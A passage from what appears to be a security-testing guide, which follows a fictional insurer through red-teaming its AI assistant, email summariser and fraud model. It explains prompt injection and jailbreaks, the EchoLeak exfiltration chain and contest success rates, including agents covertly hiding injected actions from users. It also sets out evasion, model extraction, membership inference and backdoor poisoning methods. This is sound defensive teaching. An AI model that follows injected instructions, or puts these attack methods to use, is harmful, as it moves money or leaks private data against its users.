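MITRE D3FEND's *Discover AI Model Family* gives two ways to identify a model: reading the documentation and analysing the model's responses to specially constructed inputs. The responses may indicate the model's family but not its exact version. The insurer's account with the provider should show the version. The testers also note the date, because the provider may switch a model name to a newer version during the test.

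### The insurer's map

To trace where email goes, the testers email the copy's inbox as one of their invented customers. She reports a broken window and mentions a purple canoe, a harmless phrase that nobody else is likely to use. When the testers search the copy for the phrase, they find it in the retrieval store, as the diagram led them to expect. They also find it in the notes on her claim, in a two-sentence summary that no employee wrote.

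The insurer's claims software has a feature that summarises incoming email with a language model. A manager switched it on in the spring, and nobody listed it because the insurer saw it as just a setting. The model belongs to the software vendor, so the testers record the summariser and ask permission before testing it, as the scope requires.

| Component | Input from outside | What it can do | Where its output goes | Confirmed by |
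| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Assistant's language model | Chat messages, photographs, retrieved passages, tool results | Request the tools below | Website, tools, logs | Configuration file and provider's usage records |
| Retrieval store | Documents and email from customers, doctors and repair firms | Return passages from the customer's own claims | Assistant | Search settings and two test accounts |
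| Claim look-up tool | Claim number that the model supplies | Read every claim | Assistant | Permissions of the tool's database account |
| Refund tool | Customer and amount that the model supplies | Pay up to £100 a time | Payment company (a stand-in during the test) | Source code and the stand-in's log |
| **Email summariser (missing from the client's list)** | Every incoming email | Write notes on any claim | Claim notes, which staff and the assistant read | The canoe phrase and the vendor's settings page |
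| Fraud model | Details that customers enter on claim forms | Score claims | Investigators' queue | Model registry and API replies |
| Training pipeline and registry | Past claims | Replace the live fraud model | Fraud model | Access list for the registry |

The summariser also lets anyone who knows the insurer's email address influence the claim notes. The insurer had told the testers that only staff write these notes, and the assistant's system prompt instructs the model to treat them as reliable.

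### Working backwards from the damage

Seven components allow far more attacks than the testers can try in ten days. Microsoft's AI red team (Bullwinkel and colleagues) has published how it chooses which to try. Its 80-odd operations up to October 2024 covered more than 100 products. SC Media's *Microsoft shares insights from red teaming 100 GenAI products* gives the mix as 45% apps and features, 24% models, 16% plugins (add-ons that give a model extra functions) and 15% copilots (assistants built into other software). So about three-quarters were systems with a model inside, like the insurer's assistant. The team doesn't publish how many weaknesses it found or how many tests found nothing, so its advice is based on experience and a handful of case studies.

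The team describes each attack under five headings:

- The system is the model or application under test.
- The actor is the person the testers imitate, who may be a scammer or an ordinary user.
- The tactics, techniques and procedures are the course of the attack, which the team labels with ATT&CK or ATLAS entries where it can.
- The weakness is the fault that makes the attack possible.
- The impact is the harm that follows.

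In one example from Bullwinkel and colleagues, a scammer emails someone whose AI assistant summarises their mail. The email contains a hidden instruction for the assistant to output a malicious link. The scammer is the actor, and the weakness is that the model mixes instructions with data. The impact depends on the link, which might steal data or install malware. An attack may involve several techniques, weaknesses and impacts, and one weakness may need several fixes.

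Impact comes last in the scheme, but Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend starting there and working backwards along the paths an attacker could take. They think this makes the findings more likely to relate to real risks than starting from attack techniques does. Suppose the insurer most fears paying refunds to a thief. Only the refund tool can pay, and it does so when the assistant's model calls it. The model acts on chat messages, retrieved documents and claim notes, and the summariser writes some of those notes from email. The path therefore starts with a stranger who has the insurer's email address, and the testers can check every step along it. A tester who started with known jailbreaks might have spent the first two days getting the assistant to write insults, which the scope excludes.

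The method requires someone to think of the impact first, which Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge is often difficult. They suggest asking what the system can do and where people will use it. The same language model might help a novelist or summarise patients' records, and its mistakes would do far more damage in a hospital.

Which tests are worthwhile also depends on the model's capabilities. Larger models can often read instructions in base64, an encoding that turns data into a string of ordinary characters, while a smaller model may not understand it. Bullwinkel and colleagues consider testing such "capability constrained" models with advanced encodings a likely waste of resources. When Microsoft tested its Phi-3 family, the larger models were generally better at following instructions, which may also make them easier to jailbreak.

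At the insurer, the assistant's model reads photographs, so the testers plan to test it with instructions written inside images. The fraud model takes only numbers and categories, so they don't test it for prompt injection. These choices depend on identifying each model correctly. Before dropping a group of tests, a tester should spend a few minutes confirming that the model lacks the ability those tests target.

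### Turning the map into a test plan

OWASP's AI Testing Guide supplies 32 tests, of which 14 cover the application, seven the model, six the infrastructure and five the data. Version 1.0 dates to November 2025, according to Srivastava's *OWASP AI Testing Guide (AITG)*, a guide from a security vendor. OWASP still classes the OWASP guide as an incubator project, its label for early-stage work. The chapters on threat modelling come before the tests, and one of them matches OWASP's threats to the parts of an AI system, so a team that follows the guide in order maps the system before attacking it. Several tests, such as those for toxic output and content bias, fall outside the insurer's order.

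OWASP also publishes two lists of ten risks that help testers decide what to try first. According to SC Media, the 2026 list for language-model applications keeps prompt injection in first place, followed by sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency. Next come supply chain risks, data or model poisoning, and unbounded consumption. The last four are misinformation, exposure of hidden context, weaknesses in vectors and embeddings, and poor handling of the model's output. Excessive agency, which means giving a model more tools, permissions or independence than its job needs, was sixth in the 2025 edition, according to ReversingLabs.

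OWASP (2026) says it tested its experts' judgement for this edition against thousands of real incidents. Michael Bargury, whose company Zenity sells security for AI agents, says in the same announcement that experts and incident data agreed most clearly on excessive agency. They agreed less on prompt injection. Invicti reports that prompt injection kept first place despite a gap in the incident data, which the list's editors attribute to a "defense effect", meaning that existing defences keep incident numbers down. That explanation is plausible, but it makes the top position a matter of judgement, so clients shouldn't read the order as a measure of how often each attack happens.

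The list for agents dates from December 2025 and covers what can go wrong when a model takes actions. Its ten risks run from agent goal hijack (hidden text redirects an agent) to rogue agents, and include tool misuse and identity and privilege abuse. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) says the risks are not theoretical and names a real incident for six of them. The entry on human-agent trust, which describes confident explanations that lead people to approve harmful actions, has no named incident, but an insurer whose staff approve an assistant's proposals should still test for it.

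ATLAS describes how an attacker would proceed, in 16 tactics that include reconnaissance, initial access and lateral movement (spreading from one system to others). Testers use it to order the steps of an attack and label them in the report. They can also use it to find gaps in a map. Under lateral movement, MITRE lists model registries, experiment trackers, vector databases, notebooks (documents in which data scientists run code) and training pipelines as places an attacker might go next. The insurer's map has no notebooks, so the testers ask the data scientists whether they use any.

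Combining the lists with the map and the insurer's fears gives the core of a plan.

| What the insurer fears | Path through the map | Closest entry on an OWASP list | Test in the Testing Guide |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A stranger obtains a refund | Email, summariser, claim notes, assistant, refund tool | Agent goal hijack; excessive agency | Indirect prompt injection; agentic behaviour limits |
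| A customer reads someone else's claim | Chat message, assistant, claim look-up tool | Sensitive information disclosure; identity and privilege abuse | Sensitive data leak; plugin boundary violations |
| An attacker runs up a huge provider bill | Chat message, assistant | Unbounded consumption | Resource exhaustion |
| A false claim avoids investigation | Claim form, fraud model, investigators' queue | None | Evasion attacks |
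| Someone changes which claims the model flags | Past claims, training pipeline, registry, fraud model | Data and model poisoning | Poisoned training sets |

The fourth row has no entry because OWASP wrote both lists for language models and agents. A tester who worked only from those lists would not try to get a false claim past the fraud model, though that attack may cost the insurer the most.

The plan should record the version of every list. ATLAS now has a new release every month, according to *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026). The Testing Guide is older than both of OWASP's current top tens, so testers have to match its tests to the newer entries themselves.

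### What a checklist leaves out

Testers can apply a checklist only to components that someone has found. Without the canoe, the testers could have run all 32 tests on the documented assistant and missed the route through the summariser.

Testing components separately can also miss faults that arise between them. The summariser may condense an email accurately, the search may return the right customer's notes, and the refund tool may respect its £100 limit. Each would pass its own test, yet a stranger's email could still lead to a payment. Testers also need to check whether the assistant can pay £100 to the same person 50 times, a question that no general list contains.

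Lists, like benchmarks, also cover only known harms. When Microsoft's team realised that newer models might be more persuasive than earlier chatbots, it had to devise its own way to test whether scammers could exploit them. A plan for ten days of testing should therefore leave some time unassigned, so that testers can follow up unexpected findings such as the email summary that nobody wrote.

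## Prompt injection and what an AI assistant is permitted to do

The first row of the insurer's test plan covers an attack that starts with a stranger's email and ends with a payment. The attack works only if the assistant's model treats a sentence in a claim note as an instruction and the refund tool then carries it out. The testers check the two steps separately because the insurer can change the tool but not the model, which belongs to the provider.

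### Why a model mixes up instructions and data

A program that looks up a customer in a database can send the command and the customer's name separately, so the database treats a command typed into the name field as just a name. A language model has no such separation, because it receives instructions and data as one run of text.

Developers put markers between the parts of that text and train the model to rank them. *On Task, Off Track* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual ranking, called the instruction hierarchy, in which the system prompt outranks the user, and the user outranks third-party content such as a retrieved document. But a model learns this ranking from examples, so it obeys the ranking most of the time, whereas an operating system enforces file permissions every time. Attackers also imitate the markers. In the public contest behind *Security Challenges in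 AI Agent Deployment* (2025), common successful attacks included text made to look like a new system prompt, the model's own reasoning, or the start of a new session.

Deleting every instruction from incoming documents wouldn't work. A repair firm's invoice may say "pay within 30 days and quote this reference", and a customer who asks how to pay needs an answer based on that sentence. Gong and colleagues accept that third-party content can guide a task, but it can't authorise a departure from what the user and the developer asked for. A model has to judge from the meaning of an instruction whether it guides the task or departs from it, and models sometimes get this wrong.

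### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaks

In a direct prompt injection, the attacker enters the instructions himself, for example in the insurer's chat window. In an indirect one, he hides them in something the model will read later, such as an email or a web page. OWASP AI Exchange points out that the indirect attacker usually isn't the person using the system. The model then acts with an innocent user's access, and that user may never see the hidden text.

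A jailbreak makes a model produce content that its developer trained it to refuse, such as instructions for a weapon. A prompt injection can make an assistant do something that is part of its normal work, such as paying a refund, which the developer had no reason to train it to refuse. Jailbreaks are therefore mainly the model developer's problem to fix, while an injection that moves money is mainly the problem of whoever gave the model access to the money.

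ATLAS lists prompt injection and jailbreak as separate techniques, but one input can be both. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested a model with instructions written on an image, making requests it had usually refused when they were typed as text. They describe this test as a jailbreak but label it with the ATLAS entry for prompt injection. They used the jailbreak entry for another operation, in which a model agreed to talk people into a scam after the testers assured it that nobody would be harmed. They also connected that model to speech software so that it could hold a conversation. A tester who records both how an input reached the model and what resulted does not have to choose a label.

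A harder case is a user who overrides the system prompt of an assistant that can reach only that user's own data. Say a customer gets such an assistant to drop its insurance manner and retell his own claim as a pirate story. This is a direct prompt injection, since his instructions displaced the developer's. It isn't a jailbreak, because nobody trained the model to refuse pirate stories. It is barely a security finding, because he has read nothing that he couldn't already read on the website. Small changes to the case would make it one:

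- The system prompt contains a password or the insurer's notes on spotting fraud.
- The same override works when it sits in a repair firm's invoice, so that an outsider's words act on the customer's data.
- Someone relies on the output. OWASP AI Exchange uses the example of a chatbot that quotes a price, and asks whether the quote would be legally binding.
- The assistant can issue refunds. The account is the customer's own, but the money is the insurer's.

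### Three conditions for damage

The model makes the same mistake in each of these variations, and only the conditions around it differ. In a blog post on an attack against Microsoft's Copilot, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the conditions that make data theft possible: access to private data, exposure to malicious text, and a way to send data out.

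The same reasoning covers harmful actions as well as theft. An injection does damage when untrusted content reaches a model that has access to something valuable and a way to act or send output. The impact behaves like a product of these three factors, because if any one is zero, so is the damage. A model that reads hostile web pages but has no private data or tools can do little beyond giving its user a bad answer. Nobody can measure the factors in real units, so the product is useful for reasoning about a design but not for scoring it.

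The way for data to get out is the easiest of the three to miss, because an ordinary reply may be enough. If the page showing the reply turns web addresses into links, the model can put private data in a link to the attacker's site, and clicking the link sends the data to the attacker.

Sending one hostile email and watching for a refund is a poor test. If no refund appears, the email may never have reached the model, the model may have ignored it on that occasion, or the tool may have rejected the request. Only a rejection by the tool would protect the insurer next time.

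### Checking the conditions one at a time

OWASP AI Exchange advises testers to confirm that each control works in normal use before attacking it. Otherwise they can't tell a control that failed under attack from one that never worked.

To test retrieval, the testers add a document through the route an outsider would use. It contains a harmless instruction, such as ending every answer with a particular word. They first confirm that the search returns the document, then check whether the model follows the instruction. They also plant the instruction where it should rank low, since realistic questions can bring up unexpected passages. In another test, they give the document a false author or date to see whether the model is more likely to follow the instruction when the document appears to come from staff.

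To find out what retrieval can reach, the testers bypass the model and query the search index directly from each invented customer's account, then compare the results with the permissions in the claims system. A search that returns another customer's passage has failed, even if the model does not repeat it, because the data has already crossed the trust boundary. The testers also delete a document and check that it disappears from the index and from any cached copy. Finally, they check whether the website renders links or formatting in the model's replies, or runs code in them.

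Testing stored memory takes at least two sessions. The testers place a harmless standing instruction in a document, have the assistant read it, and end the conversation. They then look for its effect in a new session. Next, they log in as the other invented customer to see whether memory leaks between accounts, and list the tools that a remembered instruction could trigger weeks later. Long conversations need their own tests. OWASP AI Exchange warns that a model may resist an attack in a single message but comply when the attacker approaches the same goal gradually over ten or more turns.

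Many agents now reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect a model to outside software. A program called an MCP server provides each set of tools, and it may belong to another company. The tools' descriptions and results both enter the model's input, so whoever controls the server can put text in front of the model. To check access, testers bypass the model and send crafted requests, such as a request for someone else's claim, straight to the server or to the gateway that guards it. Ordinary code decides whether to allow the request, so the result should be the same every time, unlike in a test that runs through a model. Testers check access this way because, according to OWASP AI Exchange, an injection can override a control that exists only in a system prompt. The server may also have conventional flaws, such as a field that passes commands on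 to a database. To find where data could be sent out, testers list the addresses that the server can contact.

When several agents work together, one agent's output becomes another's input. The testers put a harmless instruction in the material that the least privileged agent reads, then search for it in the messages that agent sends. They forge a message from another agent to see whether the receiving software checks the sender. They also need to know whose permissions apply when one agent acts on another's request. If the second agent uses its own permissions, anyone who can influence a weak agent can use a strong agent's permissions. The insurer's email summariser and assistant form such a pair, connected by the claim notes, although nobody designed them to work together.

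### Microsoft's email example and its chained operation

In a hypothetical email example from Bullwinkel and colleagues, hidden text makes an assistant show a scammer's link, so the attack reaches the user through an ordinary summary. When the victim asks for a summary of her mail, the application includes the scammer's message in the model's input. If the model follows the hidden text, the link appears to come from the victim's own assistant instead of a stranger. Microsoft calls this a cross-prompt injection attack, its term for indirect injection. An application that removed unfamiliar links from summaries would stop this attack even if the model followed the hidden text.

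In a real operation, the team chained several injections to extract private user data from an application. The testers learned the application's internal functions by prompting it in a low-resource language, one with little training text. They got the script that called those functions by planting an instruction in content the model would read. They wrote all the injections by hand, without the optimisation methods that need heavy computation and that much of the research literature covers.

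Each step supplied something the next one needed, so a barrier at any point would have limited the damage. If the script had run in an isolated environment with no access to user data, the attackers would have obtained only a list of function names. Bullwinkel and colleagues don't name the product or count the failed attempts, so the operation shows that such a chain is possible but not how often one works. They recommend that testers first try simple techniques aimed at the whole system, because real attackers are more likely to use them.

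### EchoLeak

EchoLeak was a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a worker's email and documents. Researchers at Aim Labs, part of Aim Security, reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft finished the patch in May, and the researchers published their account on 11 June, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*.

An outsider with no account could steal data by sending a single crafted email. Reddy and Gujral explain in *EchoLeak* that the attack had to get past several protections in a row, including Microsoft's classifier for cross-prompt injections and a step that removes links from replies. Willison considers it an extended version of an attack already seen in a dozen products, in which hidden instructions make a model collect private data and put it in a web address. In the familiar version the victim has to click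 the link, but EchoLeak was "zero-click", meaning the victim didn't have to do anything in particular.

TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* reports that Microsoft described the flaw as "AI command injection" and rated it critical, with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. Microsoft fixed it on its own side, so customers had nothing to install. According to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot 'zero-click' vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, Microsoft also said that nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild. Researchers had found a working attack on a widely sold product, but no theft is known.

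Aim Labs named the underlying fault an "LLM scope violation". Copilot has a strict permission system, but an email from outside, which should have no privileges, could influence what the model did with privileged data. A test that checked only whether the user was allowed to open the file would have passed, because the user was. The tester also has to check who wrote the text that led the model to use the file. EchoLeak also shows why testers should attack protections in combination, since the same email defeated both the classifier and the link removal.

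### How often injection works

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes a contest that ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025 on Gray Swan's platform, sponsored by the UK AI Security Institute and several AI companies. Nearly 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by attacking agents built on 22 language models in 44 simulated workplaces. Each scenario had an agent, simulated tools, rules and a forbidden outcome. Automated judges assessed the entries, and human experts heard appeals.

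The participants made about 1.8 million attempts and got the agents to break their rules more than 62,000 times. Every model failed repeatedly. Direct attacks succeeded in 5.7% of user sessions and indirect ones in 27.1%. For forbidden actions, as opposed to forbidden words or leaks, the rates were 4.2% and 36.8%.

Two of the scenarios resemble the insurer's assistant. In one, a medical clerk agent has a tool that can fetch the record of any of 100 patients, and only a rule in the system prompt restricts it to the current patient. The insurer's claim look-up tool has the same design. In the other, the attacker has to get a sales agent to sell insulin at ten times the legal price, even though its system prompt states the limit. In both cases a few lines of ordinary code could have enforced the rule.

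Gray Swan ran a second contest, limited to indirect injection, with 13 newer models and 464 participants. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report 8,648 successes in about 272,000 attempts. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates can't be compared with the 2025 figures to measure progress, because most attacks in this contest counted only if the agent also hid them from its user. In one scenario, the agent marks an urgent email as read and leaves it out of its summary. Participants could see the conversation and knew which action to aim for, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. Even Opus 4.5, which had the lowest rate, failed at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios.

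Testing successive models on the same benchmark makes progress easier to judge. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Anthropic's figures for its own and competitors' models. The chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. For OpenAI's models, it barely changed, from 20.8% for GPT-5.5 to 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Meta's Muse Spark had the lowest rate among competitors' models, at 16.5%. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, Anthropic also reports no successful attacks against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios.

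The same model can look strong or weak depending on the test. On that benchmark, 0.5% of single attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8. VentureBeat puts the figure at 7.03% in a coding environment against an automated attacker that adapted to the model, or 2.09% with extra safeguards switched on. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had a failure rate of about 0.05% for direct attacks and 3.77% for indirect ones in OpenAI's own tests. The insurer should give little weight to a single percentage in a provider's brochure.

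An injection's chance of success also depends on the attacker's goal. Many benchmarks use goals far removed from the user's request, such as making the model print an unrelated word. Gong and colleagues instead tried to get answers that were nearly right, like a workshop announcement with the start time moved from 10 to 11 a.m. They gave each attack three tries on seven models, and every model did worse than on the conventional goals. On language tasks such as answering questions from documents, the attacks' success rate rose by between 9.3 and 35.8 percentage points. The rate for Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained specifically to resist injection, rose from 3.2% to 36.7%. The insurer's testers should therefore try to get a £15 refund paid as £95, as well as trying for a refund that nobody mentioned.

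Some models are vulnerable to prompt injection through documents, though newer ones are much less so. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested injections in synthetic compliance documents and found that they succeeded on average 10.7% of the time against Claude Sonnet 5, 55.8% against the older GPT-4o, and more than 80% against three small open models. Sonnet 5 resisted every blunt attempt to override its instructions and let through 2% of attempts to extract data, so other kinds of attack must account for most of its average.

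A model can also score well on injection tests by doing little. *INFUSE* (2026) tested 19 models and judged 19.6% of the attacked runs to be compromised. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a much lower rate, 8.4%, but under attack the share of legitimate tasks it completed dropped from 75.0% to 52.6%. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate of 3.2% was misleadingly low because a spending cap had cut its runs short. Testers need to record whether the assistant still completed its legitimate tasks.

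An agent that resists injected text can still be vulnerable to other things an outsider plants. *APEX-Harm* (2026) tested agents in shared workspaces and found that several models were highly robust to injected instructions. But when an attacker had replaced a script that the task called for, the attack succeeded in more than 80% of cases, typically because the agent ran the script without reading it.

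Dziemian and colleagues note from earlier research that attackers who adapt to a published defence have often got past defences reported to have stopped every attack in testing.

### Permissions or training?

Many security practitioners conclude that the fix belongs in permissions, which limit what happens when a model doesn't follow its prompt. Dziemian and colleagues support this view with evidence that attacks transfer across scenarios and models. One template, with only small changes, worked in 21 of their 41 scenarios and on nine models, and attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded against the other models 44% to 81% of the time. They infer that today's models share a weakness and call for designs that constrain what an agent can do and keep untrusted text away from its decisions. Even a low success rate is a problem for an agent that reads thousands of outside messages a day, and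 an attacker loses almost nothing when an email fails.

Permissions alone are not enough. An assistant that has no access to claims and can't pay them is safe but useless. Once it can do both, no access rule can determine whether a customer deserves a refund. Training has also made a measurable difference. In the 2026 contest, a model's robustness depended more on its family and how its developer had trained it than on its general ability.

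Instructions in a prompt can help more than the case for permissions suggests. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, reports results for 11 open models on two benchmarks, with and without a short policy in the prompt telling the model to treat tool results as data and ignore any instructions in them. The table gives the attack success rates for five of the models.

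| Model | First benchmark, no policy | With policy | Second benchmark, no policy | With policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inkling 1T | 43.4% | 1.1% | 45.4% | 4.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 32.5% | 5.2% | 38.6% | 11.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 17.9% | 0.5% | 10.0% | 0.7% |
| Beam | 3.1% | 0.3% | 3.6% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The policy only slightly reduced most models' ordinary performance. But every attack used the same message, which posed as the user and was not adapted to the policy. The report says the results don't measure robustness to attackers who adapt. The zeros show that one well-known trick has stopped working on some models.

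Reflection doesn't rely on the model alone when money is involved. Beam runs a vending business in the company's New York office, and Andon Labs, Reflection's partner in the experiment, enforces spending caps and human approval of bank transfers outside the model. Testers can borrow a method from the *Beam Model Technical Report*. Because the controls limit what the model can do, the evaluators count the actions it attempts as well as the ones that succeed.

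### The insurer's refund tool

The testers first bypass the model. Logged in to the copy as one invented customer, they send a request straight to the refund tool, naming the other customer as the payee, and the stand-in records a payment. They send 50 requests for £100 each, and it records all 50. The tool's only rule is the £100 limit, so anyone who can steer the assistant's choice of payee and amount can take £5,000 in a few minutes.

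Next they test whether a stranger can steer the assistant. The software vendor owns the summariser and hasn't yet given permission to attack it, but the insurer owns the claim notes in the copy. Once the assistant's provider has agreed in writing to the injection tests, the testers add a note containing the kind of summary a hostile email might produce, then chat with the assistant as the customer. Suppose that 200 conversations lead to four refund requests. Whether that is a high rate depends on how the testers count, but even a low rate is serious for this tool, because repeated successes could empty the account £100 at a time.

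| Change | Who or what applies it | What it prevents | What remains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tell the assistant to ignore instructions in claim notes | The model | Most attempts, judging by Beam's tests | Attacks written with the new wording in mind |
| Switch to a more resistant model | The model | More of them | Some attempts, and a new round of tests after each update |
| Take the payee from the customer's login | Ordinary code | Payments to anyone else | A customer who manipulates the assistant for himself |
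| Check the amount against what the customer has paid and not yet had back | Ordinary code | Invented and repeated refunds | Refunds of real payments that the insurer doesn't owe |
| Limit the total for each customer and each day | Ordinary code | Large losses | Small ones |
| Have a claims handler approve unusual refunds | A person | Requests that look wrong | Requests that look right, or arrive when the handler is busy |

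The changes in ordinary code do most to cut the possible loss, and the insurer can make them without the provider's help. With them in place, a stranger can no longer get £5,000, though a customer might still get a small refund he isn't owed. The prompt and the choice of model affect how often that happens, and the insurer can weigh that cost against the convenience of automatic refunds. Code should also restrict the claim look-up tool, which should take the customer's identity from the login and refuse any claim number that isn't his.

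Testers should also attack the approval step. OWASP AI Exchange suggests trying urgent wording, confusing requests and large numbers of requests, since a person who has approved 40 refunds in an hour may not read the next one.

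## Attacks on the trained model: evasion, extraction, inference and poisoning

Prompt injection doesn't work on the insurer's fraud-scoring model. Attackers instead exploit the patterns that it learned from past claims.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sets out NIST's current taxonomy of these attacks. It sorts attacks on predictive models, which classify or score things, by what the attacks damage. Evasion and most poisoning damage the model's integrity, so that it makes the decision the attacker wants. Some poisoning damages availability by making the model useless to everyone. Extraction and membership inference are privacy attacks because they reveal information about the model or its training data. The taxonomy also sorts attacks by how much the attacker knows about the model. The insurer's testers have white-box access to a copy, meaning they can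 see the model and its training data, while a dishonest customer has black-box access at best.

### Evasion

In an evasion attack, someone changes an input so that the model misclassifies it. For example, an insurer's model might give each claim x a fraud score f(x) from 0 to 1, and the insurer might send every claim scoring 0.7 or more to an investigator. The attacker starts with a false claim x that scores above 0.7 and looks for an altered claim x′ with f(x′) below 0.7, while keeping the difference between x and x′ within a set limit.

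Testers usually limit changes to a photograph to those too small for a person to notice. That limit makes little sense for an insurance claim, because the investigator never sees the original. The altered claim must instead be possible and still worth making. A fraudster can choose the amount, the date of the loss and the type of damage, but he can't change when his policy began or how often he has claimed before. The testers therefore count an attack as a success only if it changes no fields outside the claimant's control and keeps at least 90% of the payout. Vassilev and colleagues cite two studies of network-security classifiers in which attack methods designed for data such as images produced impossible inputs.

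With the model file, testers can compute a gradient, which measures how fast the score changes as each input changes. They move the fields an attacker can change slightly in the direction that lowers the score, bring any impossible value back within its limits, and repeat. This method works for neural networks. If the fraud model is a collection of decision trees, its score changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient and the testers search through combinations of values instead.

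An attacker without the model file has to learn from the model's responses. A score helps him most, because he can change one field and see whether the score falls. If he sees only the decision, he can start from a claim that passes and gradually change it towards the one he wants paid. He can also practise on a substitute model and hope that the same attack works on the real one. According to Vassilev and colleagues, recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, though that figure comes from research classifiers and may not hold for insurance claims.

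### Extraction, and a query budget

Model extraction means copying a model's behaviour or parameters by querying it. The usual goal is a copy that agrees with the original on a stated share of inputs, made within a set number of queries. Vassilev and colleagues cite proofs that exact extraction is impossible, and that even extracting a functionally equivalent model is computationally prohibitive. Testers therefore have to specify in the test plan how much agreement counts as success, and on which inputs.

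A single agreement rate can be misleading. If the fraud model flags one claim in 20, a copy that never flags anything agrees with it 95% of the time. The insurer's testers therefore require their copy to match the original on 90% of the claims the original flags and 90% of the claims it passes.

The number of queries an attacker can make depends on the rate limit. While mapping the service, the testers found fraud scores in the website's traffic. Suppose a customer gets a new score each time he saves a draft claim, and the website allows each account 20 saves an hour, or 480 scores a day. The testers can query their isolated system without this limit, so they train copies of the model on larger and larger sets of its answers and find, say, that they reach both targets at 6,000 queries. They then work out how long a real customer would need to make that many.

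| Limit on the live website | 1,000 queries (evasion) | 6,000 queries (extraction) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 saves an hour, one account | 50 hours | 12.5 days |
| 20 saves an hour, two accounts | 25 hours | 6.25 days |
| 20 saves a day, one account | 50 days | 300 days |
| 20 saves a day, 30 accounts | Under 2 days | 10 days |

A daily limit would inconvenience few honest customers, and a fraudster would have to buy 30 policies to get round it. Vassilev and colleagues warn that determined attackers with enough resources can defeat query limits. The insurer could also stop sending the score to the browser, which is a cheaper fix.

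A fraudster has more reason to copy the fraud model than a competitor that might want it for its own use. With a copy on his own computer, he can try any number of false claims without the insurer seeing the attempts. Vassilev and colleagues likewise say that extraction is often a step towards other attacks.

### Membership inference

Membership inference means deciding whether a particular record was in a model's training data. In the formal version, the attacker receives a record and access to the model, and answers "in" or "out". The attacker's score is the share of training records called "in" (the true-positive rate) minus the share of other records called "in" (the false-positive rate). Guessing scores 0 and a perfect attack scores 1.

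The simplest way to infer whether a record was in the training data is to check whether the model's error on it is below a threshold, because training reduces a model's error on its training records. The attacker can also use more computation to train many "shadow" models on similar data and learn how a model behaves on records it has and hasn't trained on. Vassilev and colleagues report that the threshold method and the original shadow-model method have similar precision when the attacker can tolerate few false positives.

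Two attacks with the same score can pose different risks to the people in the data. Suppose the testers try two attacks on 1,000 claims from the training data and 1,000 others. The first labels 550 of the training claims and 450 of the others "in", so only 55% of its "in" labels are correct. The second labels 101 training claims and one other claim "in", so 99% of its "in" labels are correct. Both attacks score 0.10. The testers should report the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate alongside this score. The claims outside the training data should also come from the same months as the training claims, or the attack may only be telling old claims from new ones.

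Differential privacy limits the score by adding noise during training so that no single record affects the result much. The parameter ε sets its strength, and in its strictest form the score can be at most (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1), or about 0.46 when ε is 1. The US Census Bureau used an ε of 19.61 for its 2020 release, which makes the limit practically 1, so it rules out almost nothing. Developers often choose large values of ε to preserve accuracy, so Vassilev and colleagues recommend also running attacks to measure how much the model leaks.

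An attacker would gain little from using this attack against the insurer. He needs the whole claim record already, and he could guess that an insurer trained its model on its own past claims. The attack would matter more if the data scientists had trained a model only on people with a rare illness, because membership in the training data would then reveal a diagnosis.

### Poisoning

Poisoning alters the training data to change a model's later behaviour. The attacker adds or changes at most k records in the training set, and succeeds if the model trained on the result makes the decision he wants. An availability attack ruins the model for everyone, so ordinary accuracy checks usually reveal it. A targeted attack changes the decision on a few chosen cases. A backdoor attack trains the model to respond to a trigger, such as an unusual combination of values, which the attacker must later include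 in his own input. Targeted and backdoor attacks can leave overall accuracy almost unchanged, so validation on past claims may miss them.

Planting text in a retrieval store is also called poisoning, but it doesn't change the model. An attacker who can replace the stored model file doesn't need to tamper with the training data.

A claimant controls what his claim says but not the label an investigator gives it. Researchers call this a "clean-label" setting, and poisoning the model this way typically takes more false records than an attack that also controls the labels. The insurer may be making poisoning easier if its data scientists treat every uninvestigated claim as honest. A fraudster can then file small, plausible claims that all name the same repair firm, and the next training run may teach the model that the firm is safe.

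Vassilev and colleagues consider poisoning difficult in practice because it requires some control over training, but they list three real cases. In 2016, Twitter users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay within a day. Around the same time, spammers sent millions of emails to shift Gmail's spam filter. Attackers also submitted near-identical samples of one ransomware family to VirusTotal, a malware-sharing service, so that it would misclassify that family. All three systems kept learning from material that outsiders supplied, so testers should ask how often the insurer retrains its model and who supplies the labels.

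The test runs on the copy of the training pipeline. The testers add 0, 10, 30, 100 or 300 false claims, retrain the model, and check the scores of a few chosen fraudulent claims and the overall accuracy. Training involves chance, so they do five runs for each number of false claims. At half an hour per run, the 25 runs take 12.5 hours, or one night.

### Fitting the attacks into two or three weeks

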